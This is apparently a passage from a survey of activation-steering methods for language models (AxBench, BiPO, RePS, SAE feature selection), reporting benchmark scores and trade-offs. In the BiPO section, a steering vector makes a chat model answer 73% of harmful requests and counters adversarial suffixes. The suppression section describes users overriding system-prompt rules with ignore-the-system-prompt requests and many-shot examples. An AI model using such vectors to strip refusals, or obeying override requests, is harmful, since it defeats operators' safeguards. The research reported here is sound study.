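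Detection is also an easier test than steering. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying a vector by 100 doesn't change the AUROC, whereas steering depends heavily on the size of the added vector. A text's detection score also comes from its highest-scoring token, so a detector can succeed by recognising one word, while steering changes every token, including those where the concept would be out of place.

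For SAEs, the two tests use different directions. The encoder's weights detect the concept, and the decoder's vector steers towards it. A low detection score could mean that the encoder is poor or that the feature's description is wrong. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) repeated the detection test on ten concepts at layer 31 of the 9B model and again found an SAE AUROC of about 0.70, so the weak result is not specific to one set of test texts.

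The trained vector's score of 0.026 needs a different explanation, because its loss directly rewards writing about the concept. Wu and colleagues rescaled the other learned vectors to length one but left this one at its trained length, then multiplied all of them by the steering factor and the concept's largest activation. If that activation was 40, even the smallest factor, 0.2, would add the vector at eight times its trained length. They also chose the training settings based on detection performance rather than steering performance.

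Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, attribute the failure to training with a coefficient fixed at 1. They list scores of 0.663 and 0.788 in two settings for the same loss with varying coefficients, compared with 0.072 and 0.024 for the original vector. The original result is therefore evidence against that training recipe, but only weak evidence against trained vectors in general.

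### What a stronger push cost

Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept rating against the relevance rating as the coefficient rose. Relevance fell steadily for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so beyond some point a larger coefficient lowered both ratings. At the later layers, the concept rating mostly kept rising.

ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given relevance rating. This suggests that its kind of training gives more control for the same loss of quality. It is better evidence for that than the overall scores are, because simply steering harder can't produce such a lead. But two outputs with the same relevance rating can differ in fluency.

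The overall score also sets no minimum standard for the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests the effect of requiring both relevance and fluency to reach a threshold on three models. The ranking of the methods stayed the same at every threshold with enough data to compare them. Above 1.2 out of 2, however, scores dropped sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects. Above 1.7, no concept remained for which every method passed on every model. Much of the success AxBench measures therefore comes with text that a stricter test would reject.

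### Prompting as the baseline

The prompting baseline uses no labelled examples and has no coefficient to tune. GPT-4o-mini receives the concept's description and writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept, even where it seems out of place. AxBench puts this prompt before the user's request.

Prompting's lead came almost entirely from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting and LoReFT both averaged 0.71, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at layer 10. On the 9B model, prompting averaged 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting. ReFT-r1 had no similar gain, scoring 0.63 at layer 20 of the larger model and 0.40 at layer 31.

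Jørgensen and Hansen improved the choice of SAE features, but steering with them still did worse than prompting. They note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters much more for judging how well a method has located a concept inside the model than for controlling the output, since someone who only wants control can use prompting anyway.

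The wording of the prompt matters too, so a method that beats prompting may have beaten only a poor prompt. Yang and colleagues tested AxBench's tailored prompts, written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and a fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the concept even if it makes no sense. On Gemma 2 2B, the fixed sentence raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30, while the tailored prompts raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11.

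Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy shifted some tokens strongly and barely moved others. Adding the same αv everywhere can't reproduce this, so they let the strength depend on the activation:

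h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match those under the prompt. The training data can exclude responses in which the prompt failed, so the method can in principle outperform the prompt it imitates. On AxBench, it outscored prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. Its supervision comes from the model's own activations under an instruction, which may be more informative than a label for whether a text contains the concept.

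Prompting has weaknesses that the main AxBench score doesn't measure. When Bao and colleagues edited the user's instructions to include requests to suppress the concept, prompting was the least robust method they tested. Prompting also lowered accuracy on unrelated work, from 79% to 61% on a short version of GSM8K with Gemma 2 2B. But vectors added at every token lowered it far more, to 11% for one trained on the positive responses.

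### How far the results generalise

AxBench's concepts are an unusual sample of what people might want to control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that SAE features are often very specific and are not organised by domain or level of detail, and that AxBench samples its test requests without regard to the concept. It might pair a request for a recipe with a concept from computer code. Steering towards honesty or a friendlier tone does not create this mismatch, so a method's rank on AxBench may not hold for those goals.

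A language model wrote AxBench's concept descriptions, and some don't match the SAE features they describe. In those cases, the SAE method steers towards whatever its feature represents, while the other methods learn from examples that fit the description. This puts the SAE method at a disadvantage, even though taking the concepts from SAEs should have favoured it by giving every concept a matching feature. The SAE method's score therefore partly depends on how accurate the descriptions are, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that this matters.

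GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts, and it also judged the outputs. This could favour methods that express a concept the way GPT-4o-mini does. To check the judge, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 outputs from six methods. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, which had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The judge was about as reliable as another human rater, but the people didn't agree closely with each other, so small differences between methods mean little unless they hold over many outputs.

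The limit of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, could favour either steering or prompting. In a longer answer, strong steering might cause more repetition, but a prompted model might also stop following its instruction.

### Reruns in 2026

Yang and colleagues ran the largest follow-up, testing 23 methods on AxBench's concepts. They removed the mismatch in the training data by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write both responses in each pair to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The table shows how much each method changed the three ratings relative to the unsteered model, on Gemma 2 2B at layer 20 for 50 concepts. Each method uses the coefficient that gave it the best overall score.

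| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Trained vector (SSV) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

ReFT-r1 raised the concept score more than twice as much as difference in means did, so it kept its advantage even with cleaner pairs. It lost slightly more relevance but less fluency. The trained vector worked this time, but it damaged the text more than ReFT-r1 did for almost the same gain in concept score. The linear probe and both ways of choosing an SAE feature are left out because they improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

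More labels would probably not improve difference in means much. On the 9B model, Yang and colleagues found that it had much of its full effect with a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed more of the 144 to get close to its best. This is because an average settles quickly and further examples only make it more precise, whereas training can use them to change the direction.

The loss of quality also depended on the language of the request. With requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference in means expressed the concept as strongly as in English but lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency. ReFT-r1's losses nearly doubled. Prompting lost more relevance than in English but hardly any fluency.

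Yang and colleagues then averaged the eleven side effects they measured. Some methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but none did so with a smaller average side effect. To check that this didn't depend on weighting the side effects equally, they tried a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights favoured only a few side effects, it held in 89% of sets on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

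Scores on the benchmark have risen with better tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for a LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 for Wu and colleagues' LoRA. A smaller trained "shift adapter" reached 0.867. The training data and settings may differ in other ways, but such a large gap between two versions of one method is a reason not to read too much into any single ranking.

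There is less evidence on larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting by training on preferences. Bao and colleagues tested models as large as Qwen2.5-32B, with 100 concepts. On that model, their best vector, trained on preferences and added at only a few prompt tokens, scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting. It also beat prompting on Gemma 2 2B (0.803 to 0.698) but lost on the 9B model (0.905 to 1.075), so model size alone doesn't determine which method does better.

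Other groups have extended the test. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a single network that learns from about 16,000 concepts and then steers towards concepts it has not seen, using only their descriptions. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of the concepts on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. All of these 2026 experiments used models released in 2024. No one has yet tested on AxBench whether a steering vector could match prompting on a current model, which follows instructions far better.

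## Vectors trained on preferred responses: BiPO and RePS

Training on preference pairs uses a rejected response as well as a preferred one. BiPO applied this idea to steering vectors in 2024. RePS adapted it in 2025 to the odd concepts in AxBench, where RePS scored far above difference in means. Most of that improvement came from changes to the training procedure that also help vectors trained without preferences.

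### BiPO: comparing whole responses

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, started from the observation that a model's continuation can contradict the answer letter that CAA appends to a question. CAA uses the activation at that letter, on the assumption that the model represents the matching behaviour there. One of their questions is whether to report a gold deposit worth billions, and option A is to keep it secret. When they appended "A" and added the CAA vector, Llama 2 7B Chat advised against keeping the gold. In their jailbreak data, every training example had this mismatch.

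BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization) therefore drops the answer letters and looks at what the vector does to the probability of complete responses. Let x be the question, y⁺ the target response and y⁻ the opposite one. The loss for one pair is

Δ = log [P(y⁺ | x; h + dv) / P(y⁺ | x; h)] − log [P(y⁻ | x; h + dv) / P(y⁻ | x; h)]

L = −log σ(dβΔ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1. Each fraction compares the steered model with the unsteered one, known as the reference model, so Δ measures how far steering has shifted the odds towards the target. The direction d is 1 or −1, drawn at random for each batch. When d is 1, the program adds v and the loss falls as Δ rises. When d is −1, it subtracts v and the loss falls as Δ drops below zero, so the preference flips and v has to work in both directions.

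Suppose adding v raises the log-probability of the target response from −60 to −54 and lowers that of the opposite response from −40 to −44. Then Δ = 6 + 4 = 10, and the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, down from 0.69 before training.

Cao and colleagues trained on 307 to 700 examples per behaviour, and GPT-4 rated the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat from 1 to 4. Adding the vector for power-seeking raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. The model answered no harmful requests when unsteered or with a CAA vector, but it answered 73% of them with the BiPO vector. When an adversarial suffix had raised the rate to 16%, subtracting the BiPO vector reduced it to 0%, while subtracting the CAA vector left it unchanged.

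These comparisons added each vector once, at a coefficient of 1. Since BiPO's training can adjust the length of its vector, CAA may have lost partly because its steering was weaker. The evidence on quality is also thin. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the unsteered 45.9% at coefficients of 1 and −1, but the printed example in which the model expresses eagerness to be President used a coefficient of 2. Cao and colleagues did not score fluency or coherence, which can collapse even when MMLU accuracy barely changes.

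### A test on Gemini

BiPO also had a rare test on a commercial model, Gemini 1.5. In 2025 Alex Turner, who led the activation addition paper, and Mark Kurzeja described work at Google DeepMind to train BiPO vectors for the model on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

The vector raised the accuracy of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 points. A LoRA raised it by 18 points, and putting the same 256 questions into the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. Some vectors raised accuracy by about 11 points without lowering performance on other multiple-choice tests, but steering lowered the model's MMLU score when it had to reason step by step.

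After DeepMind updated the model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with 256 examples now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The vector was as effective as before, but the new model improved much more with examples in its prompt, and the team ended the project. In free-form answers, the vectors now made the model slightly less truthful. Turner and Kurzeja call the result "largely negative" and warn that TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness well, so the vectors may reflect quirks of its answer options.

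The team also found that an ordinary preference loss, without the random flips of direction, worked about as well as BiPO. The flips may therefore matter only if you want to subtract the vector as well as add it.

### What RePS changes

BiPO's pairs contain two believable answers to a question, but AxBench's pairs do not. In one AxBench pair, the request is "What is a Fixed asset in finance?" and the concept is biochemical compounds. The preferred response, which an unsteered model would almost never write, likens fixed assets to proteins and enzymes, while the rejected one is a plain, correct definition.

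Wu and colleagues, several of whom also built AxBench, designed RePS (reference-free preference steering) for such cases. They argue that a loss tied to the reference model holds the vector back, because that model is unlikely to produce the behaviour the vector is meant to produce. BiPO's formula supports their argument, since it rewards a large change from the starting point, which may still leave the target response very unlikely. For example, if the target response starts 200 units of log-probability below the ordinary one and steering narrows the gap by 60, the push from BiPO's loss falls to about 0.5% of its initial strength, although the ordinary response is still ahead by 140.

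For adding the concept, RePS replaces Δ with

Δ⁺ = (w / |y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x; h + αv) − (1 / |y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x; h + αv)

w = max(log P(y⁻ | x; h) − log P(y⁺ | x; h), 1)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The comparison is now between the two responses under steering, and the unsteered model matters only through the weight w.

Dividing the log-probability by response length comes from SimPO, a method for fine-tuning whole models. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 150-token response scores far below a 50-token one even if each token is equally likely. Without the division, a vector could reduce the loss by favouring the shorter response.

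The weight w is meant to strengthen training on target responses that are improbable under the unsteered model, and it can become very large. For example, if two responses each have 100 tokens, with an average log-probability per token of −0.5 for the ordinary one and −2.5 for the target, then w = 250 − 50 = 200. If steering brings both averages to −1.5, Δ⁺ is 200 × (−1.5) + 1.5 = −298.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ⁺ is still at full strength. It would weaken only if the model gave each token of the target a probability above 99%.

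In this case the formula is nearly plain language modelling on the target response, plus a term 200 times weaker that makes the ordinary response less likely. This would explain why Wu and colleagues found that RePS and language modelling learn vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept. RePS differs from language modelling mostly in how much it emphasises the least likely targets.

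The treatment of suppression changes too. BiPO subtracts the vector, which suits behaviours with a real opposite, such as seeking and shunning power. Biochemistry has no opposite, and suppressing it just means leaving it out. In the second half of its loss, RePS therefore removes the direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

With v = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), this gives (0, 1). An activation of (−3, 1) stays as it is, because its component along v is negative and only positive components are removed. The two responses then swap roles in the loss, so that the ordinary response is the preferred one, and training minimises the sum of both halves. The weight in this half is usually 1, so it has little influence compared with a weight of 200 in the other.

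The last change, coefficient sampling, draws α at random for each training step instead of fixing it at 1. The possible values are the even numbers from 2 to 20 for Gemma 2, and ten times those values for Gemma 3.

### Preferences against language modelling

Wu and colleagues trained single vectors with each loss on the same 72 requests per concept, and scored them with AxBench's combined score.

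| Model and layer | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

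RePS beat language modelling in every row, by 0.04 to 0.10 on Gemma 2 and by less on Gemma 3. It beat prompting only in the first row. The Gemma 3 scores are not comparable with the others, because the Gemma 3 models could write 768 tokens instead of 128 and their vectors were trained on better-matched requests.

The preference loss helped less consistently when Wu and colleagues used it to train larger interventions. It improved LoRA in all six settings but LoReFT in only four. On the 9B and larger models, the single vector mostly did better than either. On Gemma 3 12B, it scored 1.230, against 0.950 for LoRA and 0.651 for LoReFT. Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer hyperparameter search would help LoRA and LoReFT.

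BiPO's low scores in this comparison don't show how it would perform with sampled coefficients. BiPO was trained with α fixed at 1, while language modelling and RePS used sampled coefficients. Language modelling had also failed with a fixed coefficient, scoring even lower than BiPO.

The tuning may also have favoured RePS slightly. Wu and colleagues chose the settings for each loss from the same 72 combinations, but they based the choice on scores for just three concepts, which they had picked as representative using vectors trained with RePS. The best settings they found for Gemma 2 2B used 216 training steps for RePS and 36 for language modelling.

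An independent test supports the ranking. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues got 0.947 with RePS and 0.798 with language modelling, both with sampled coefficients.

### Why the trained vector stopped failing

The new training recipe improved on AxBench's original result by much more than preferences did. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the recipe raised the score of the vector trained by language modelling from 0.072 to 0.663, and RePS added another 0.093. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the recipe added 0.764 and preferences added 0.104.

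The most likely cause is the coefficient. Activations in these models are long lists of fairly large numbers, so adding a short vector barely changes them. With α fixed at 1, the vector v has to grow before it has much effect, and the optimiser limits how far it can move at each step. With α at 10, the same movement in v changes the activation ten times as much. Wu and colleagues chose the range of coefficients so that αv would be about as long as a typical activation. Their trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30.

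Sampling also helps by training the vector at the strengths it will have in use, which was not done for AxBench's original vector. With RePS, Gemma 2 is tested at fourteen coefficients from 2 to 50, ten of which also occur in training.

In an ablation, Wu and colleagues ran their search for good settings with and without coefficient sampling. Without it, scores varied far more between runs, so a good result depended much more on choosing the other settings well. AxBench had chosen those settings by how well the vector detected concepts, whereas the RePS search chose them by steering score. No experiment on the full benchmark changes only the sampling or only the selection criterion, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

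Bao and colleagues trained α together with v. They analysed how training changes as a model's activations get wider, and concluded that α should start large, in proportion to the square root of the width. They also concluded that if the width quadruples, the learning rate for α should double and the rate for v should halve. They used the trained α at test time, so they didn't have to search for a coefficient for each concept.

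| Model | Language modelling, sampled α | Language modelling, trained α | Preferences, sampled α | Preferences, trained α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.663 | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.788 | 0.821 | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.947 | 0.982 |

Training α helped language modelling much more than preference training, shrinking the advantage of preference training from 0.09–0.15 to 0.03–0.07. Part of RePS's apparent gain from using rejected responses therefore came from compensating for a training recipe that could still be improved.

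### Does the extra score cost quality?

Yang and colleagues compared RePS and prompting with the unsteered Gemma 2 2B, rating concept, relevance and fluency separately. RePS raised the concept rating by 0.92, nearly as much as prompting did (0.96). But RePS lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.17, while prompting lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01.

RePS did better than the trained vector from AxBench on all three ratings and lost only about half as much fluency. Its use of preferences may not explain all of this improvement, because the two methods also differ in their training recipes. The advantage in quality shrank outside English. With requests in four other languages, RePS expressed the concept almost as strongly as in English, but its loss of relevance rose to 0.82 and its loss of fluency to 0.43.

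Some of the lost relevance comes from the preference labels. In the finance example, the preferred response evades the question and the rejected one answers it. A vector that captures this preference accurately will make the model answer less directly, even at a moderate coefficient.

The results on unrelated tasks are worse. Bao and colleagues tested their steered models on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K. The vectors below all have a trained α and act on every token.

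| Model | Training | AxBench score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | – | 54.0% | 79.0% |
| | language modelling | 0.736 | 41.5% | 10.7% |
| | preferences | 0.769 | 37.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | – | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| | language modelling | 0.821 | 54.2% | 8.6% |
| | preferences | 0.886 | 41.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | – | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| | language modelling | 0.919 | 41.1% | 6.6% |
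| | preferences | 0.982 | 39.2% | 6.9% |

Both kinds of vector left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. On the 9B model, training on preferences raised the steering score by 0.065 and lowered MMLU accuracy by a further 13 points. The preference vectors may just steer more strongly, and if so, a smaller coefficient would narrow the difference. We can't tell from these figures, because each vector is reported at only one strength.

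Vectors trained with the two losses also fail differently when the steering coefficient is far too high. Wu and colleagues asked a model which herbs to dry while steering it towards enjoyable experiences at α = 40, twice the highest coefficient used in training. The RePS vector produced rambling phrases about joyful gatherings, and the language-modelling vector produced mostly commas and isolated words. Neither answer mentioned a herb. The judge's fluency ratings followed similar trends for both vectors, so they do not reflect this difference.

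### Suppressing a concept

Vectors trained with RePS can also keep a concept out of the text. Wu and colleagues tested this on requests for the concept. They subtracted the vector, although they had trained it to suppress the concept by removing the direction.

Prompting did best, scoring 1.30 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.26 on the 27B model. RePS scored 1.04 and 1.03, and language modelling 0.91 and 0.94. On the Gemma 2 models, RePS did slightly worse than language modelling in all four settings, which is consistent with the suppression half of its loss having little influence.

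When users tried to override the system prompt, the order reversed and the RePS vector did better. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 rules, such as avoiding emojis, and added requests to ignore the system prompt. On the 27B model, a system prompt placed before the request scored 0.28 and one placed after it scored 0.14, while the RePS vector, which contains no instruction for the attacker to cancel, scored 0.73. The attack worked better on larger models because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's.

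A longer attack, with up to 200 example answers that break the rule, gave a less clear result on the 12B model. The vector did far better than a system prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it. Vectors were also much better at some rules than others. They could suppress emojis or a particular language, but had little success suppressing the passive voice or the past tense.

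### HyperSteer: a vector from a description

RePS needs new examples and a new training run for each concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the parameters of another. The hypernetwork turns a description such as "references to legal terminology" into a steering vector. Its training used about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with 72 requests each, and a language-modelling loss on the steered model's responses.

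There are three versions, which differ in their input. The first takes only the concept's description, so it produces one vector per concept. The second also takes the user's request. The third takes the activations that the steered model computes for that request, so it can produce a different vector for each request. The table gives scores at layer 20. Unseen concepts are those that never occurred in training.

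| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

On unseen concepts, the best version beat ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically for those concepts but did worse than prompting. The large gap between the first and third versions suggests that a good part of the gain comes from fitting the vector to the request, which a fixed vector cannot do. Scores on unseen concepts rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of training concepts.

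*Beyond Steering Vector* describes a successor, FLAS, that moves each activation in three small steps and recalculates the direction at each step. On unseen concepts, it scored 1.015 with the 2B model and 1.113 with the 9B model. Both scores were higher than prompting's, but the 9B lead was only 0.022. With 500 or 1,900 training concepts, FLAS still scored lower than prompting on the 2B model.

The separate ratings make this lead less impressive. In the test by Yang and colleagues on the 2B model, FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06, more than prompting did, but it also lowered relevance by 0.67, about six times as much as prompting did. HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.79 and lowered relevance by 0.34. When the requests were not in English, the concept gain from FLAS fell to 0.47.

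### What the supervision costs

Preference training needs little data and computing time for a single concept. RePS takes 72 pairs and five to eight minutes on a data-centre processor, plus a search for the best coefficient. The rejected responses add little work because they are ordinary answers that a model can write without any special prompt. Using them gives a gain of 0.01 to 0.15 over language modelling on the same target responses, which is reasonable for the extra work.

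More elaborate supervision hardly raised the score, though it took much more computation. Wu and colleagues used a language model to analyze the requests on which a first vector failed and write new training examples aimed at those failures. The score jumped when they left the end-of-text marker out of the training responses, but they suspect this is only because the judge prefers longer answers.

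A hypernetwork makes sense only for someone who needs many concepts. Sun and colleagues measured the computation required to match ReFT-r1's loss on an evaluation set of ten concepts. ReFT-r1 needs about 666 trillion operations per concept. On the curve they fitted, HyperSteer needs less than that once it trains on about 280 concepts, and about 88 trillion per concept when it trains on all 16,000. The total for 16,000 concepts is about 2,100 times the computation for one ReFT-r1 vector, not counting the work of writing more than a million responses.

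GPT-4o-mini wrote those responses, like the preferred ones for RePS, when prompted to include the concept. A description that can produce the training data can often steer the model directly when used in a prompt. Preference pairs should be most valuable for behaviours that people can recognise in examples but can't easily put into a prompt. AxBench has no such behaviours, because each of its concepts begins as a written description.

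## Directions found without labels, and how they are chosen

The trained vectors in the last section all start from examples of the wanted output. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), training first produces thousands of directions without such examples, and someone then looks for one that fits the goal. In AxBench, SAE features steered far worse than ReFT-r1. Several later papers attribute this more to how the features were chosen than to the features themselves. The better selection methods in these papers often reintroduce labels or an LLM judge.

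### Adding a feature or clamping it

One way to steer with a single SAE feature is to add its decoder vector d to the activation:

h′ = h + αmd

Here m is the largest activation recorded for the feature, so α = 1 pushes about as hard as the feature's strongest natural activation.

The other way is clamping, which sets the feature's entry in the code to a fixed value c. Jørgensen and Hansen encode h, set aside the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, replace the one entry, decode the result and add the set-aside part back. Because the decoder is linear, everything cancels except the change in that entry:

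h′ = h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's activation before the change. With c = 100, a token on which the feature is inactive gets a push of 100d, and a token on which it is already at 30 gets 70d. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, only about 10 of 131,000 features are active on a typical token. Clamping therefore usually amounts to adding a fixed vector. The two methods differ mainly once the text is about the concept, where clamping pushes less hard.

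In 2024 Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet in this way so that it would bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Later that year, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias on the same model in *Evaluating Feature Steering*. Steering factors between about −5 and 5 left the model's general abilities mostly intact, but stronger steering damaged them. Steering some features also changed biases other than the one in the feature's description.

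Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the bridge demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B and an Eiffel Tower feature. The best steering strength was about half the length of a typical activation at the steered layer, and only a narrow range around it was usable. Clamping the feature's activation worked better than adding the feature's vector.

### Features that respond and features that produce

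A language model usually writes a feature's description from texts that activate the feature. The description therefore covers what the feature responds to, which may differ from what it makes the steered model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

Both scores use the logit lens, which converts the feature's decoder vector into token scores with the same step the model applies to its final activations. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list L. If the feature directly affects the output, it should make these tokens more likely.

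To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues take the token with the highest activation from each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that are in L.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the feature is pushed up with a steering factor of 10. Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r its rank, and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

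P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. The output score is therefore almost the same as the gain in probability.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

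Two examples from the 2B model show the difference. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it has no effect at moderate strength. At high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best strength the model describes a girl whose hair is a mess, but at higher strength it only repeats "hair". So a feature with a high output score still works only within a limited range of strengths.

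### What filtering by output score gains

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of tokens from L in short continuations of 50 neutral prompts rose from about 0.5 without filtering to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not raise the average. This test is partly circular, because L also defines the output score.

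AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the described concept rather than for tokens in L. The table gives the results on Gemma 2 9B.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their filtered scores are 86% higher than their own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31.

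Even without filtering, Arad and colleagues' scores were higher than AxBench's because they used different instructions, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and much larger maximum steering factors. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five outputs before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each output first. Suppose one output has ratings of (2, 0, 2) and another has (0, 2, 2). Both score 0 under AxBench's rule, but averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), which scores 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it.

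The filter also changes which concepts are scored, because it drops those whose features fail the test instead of finding better features for them. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of features. At layer 31 the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1's published 0.401, but ReFT-r1's score covers every concept. Steering towards a discarded concept would still require another method.

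As a warning, the output score is useful and cheap. It takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

### Why activations alone can mislead

Ranking features by how well their activations track a behaviour, like training a probe, can favour directions that don't produce the behaviour, and more data may not help. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal in ordinary text, but the model's output depends only on the second. Both entries track the output equally well however much ordinary text is collected, so the ranking can't show that changing the first has no effect.

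Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. Observations of activations and outputs do not usually determine the effect of an intervention, not even its sign. Their alternative is to use the gradient. For an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer, the predicted effect of a small push along d is the average of

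d · ∇F(h)

over the prompts, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When switching off a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases and the probes in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% because they used only the last token and often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

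The gradient is reliable only for moderate pushes. It usually had the right sign when the push was as large as the feature's maximum activation, but at five times that size, the actual effect per unit of push differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. AxBench's steering factors go up to 5, so a gradient can help shortlist features, but they still need testing at the intended strength. Guo and colleagues did not measure text quality, and their method requires someone to specify the output F.

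### Do readable features steer better?

SAE developers try to make features that people can understand, in part because they hope such features will be useful for control. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B.

Wang and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering as in AxBench. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time.

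The link was stronger, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative among those with more than 500. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that using a sparser SAE made little difference to steering on Gemma 2 9B.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose features, based on how sharply the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated. They compute

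C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

over the k most likely tokens, once with the feature amplified and once without, and prefer features that change C the most in either direction. The table gives the average steering scores.

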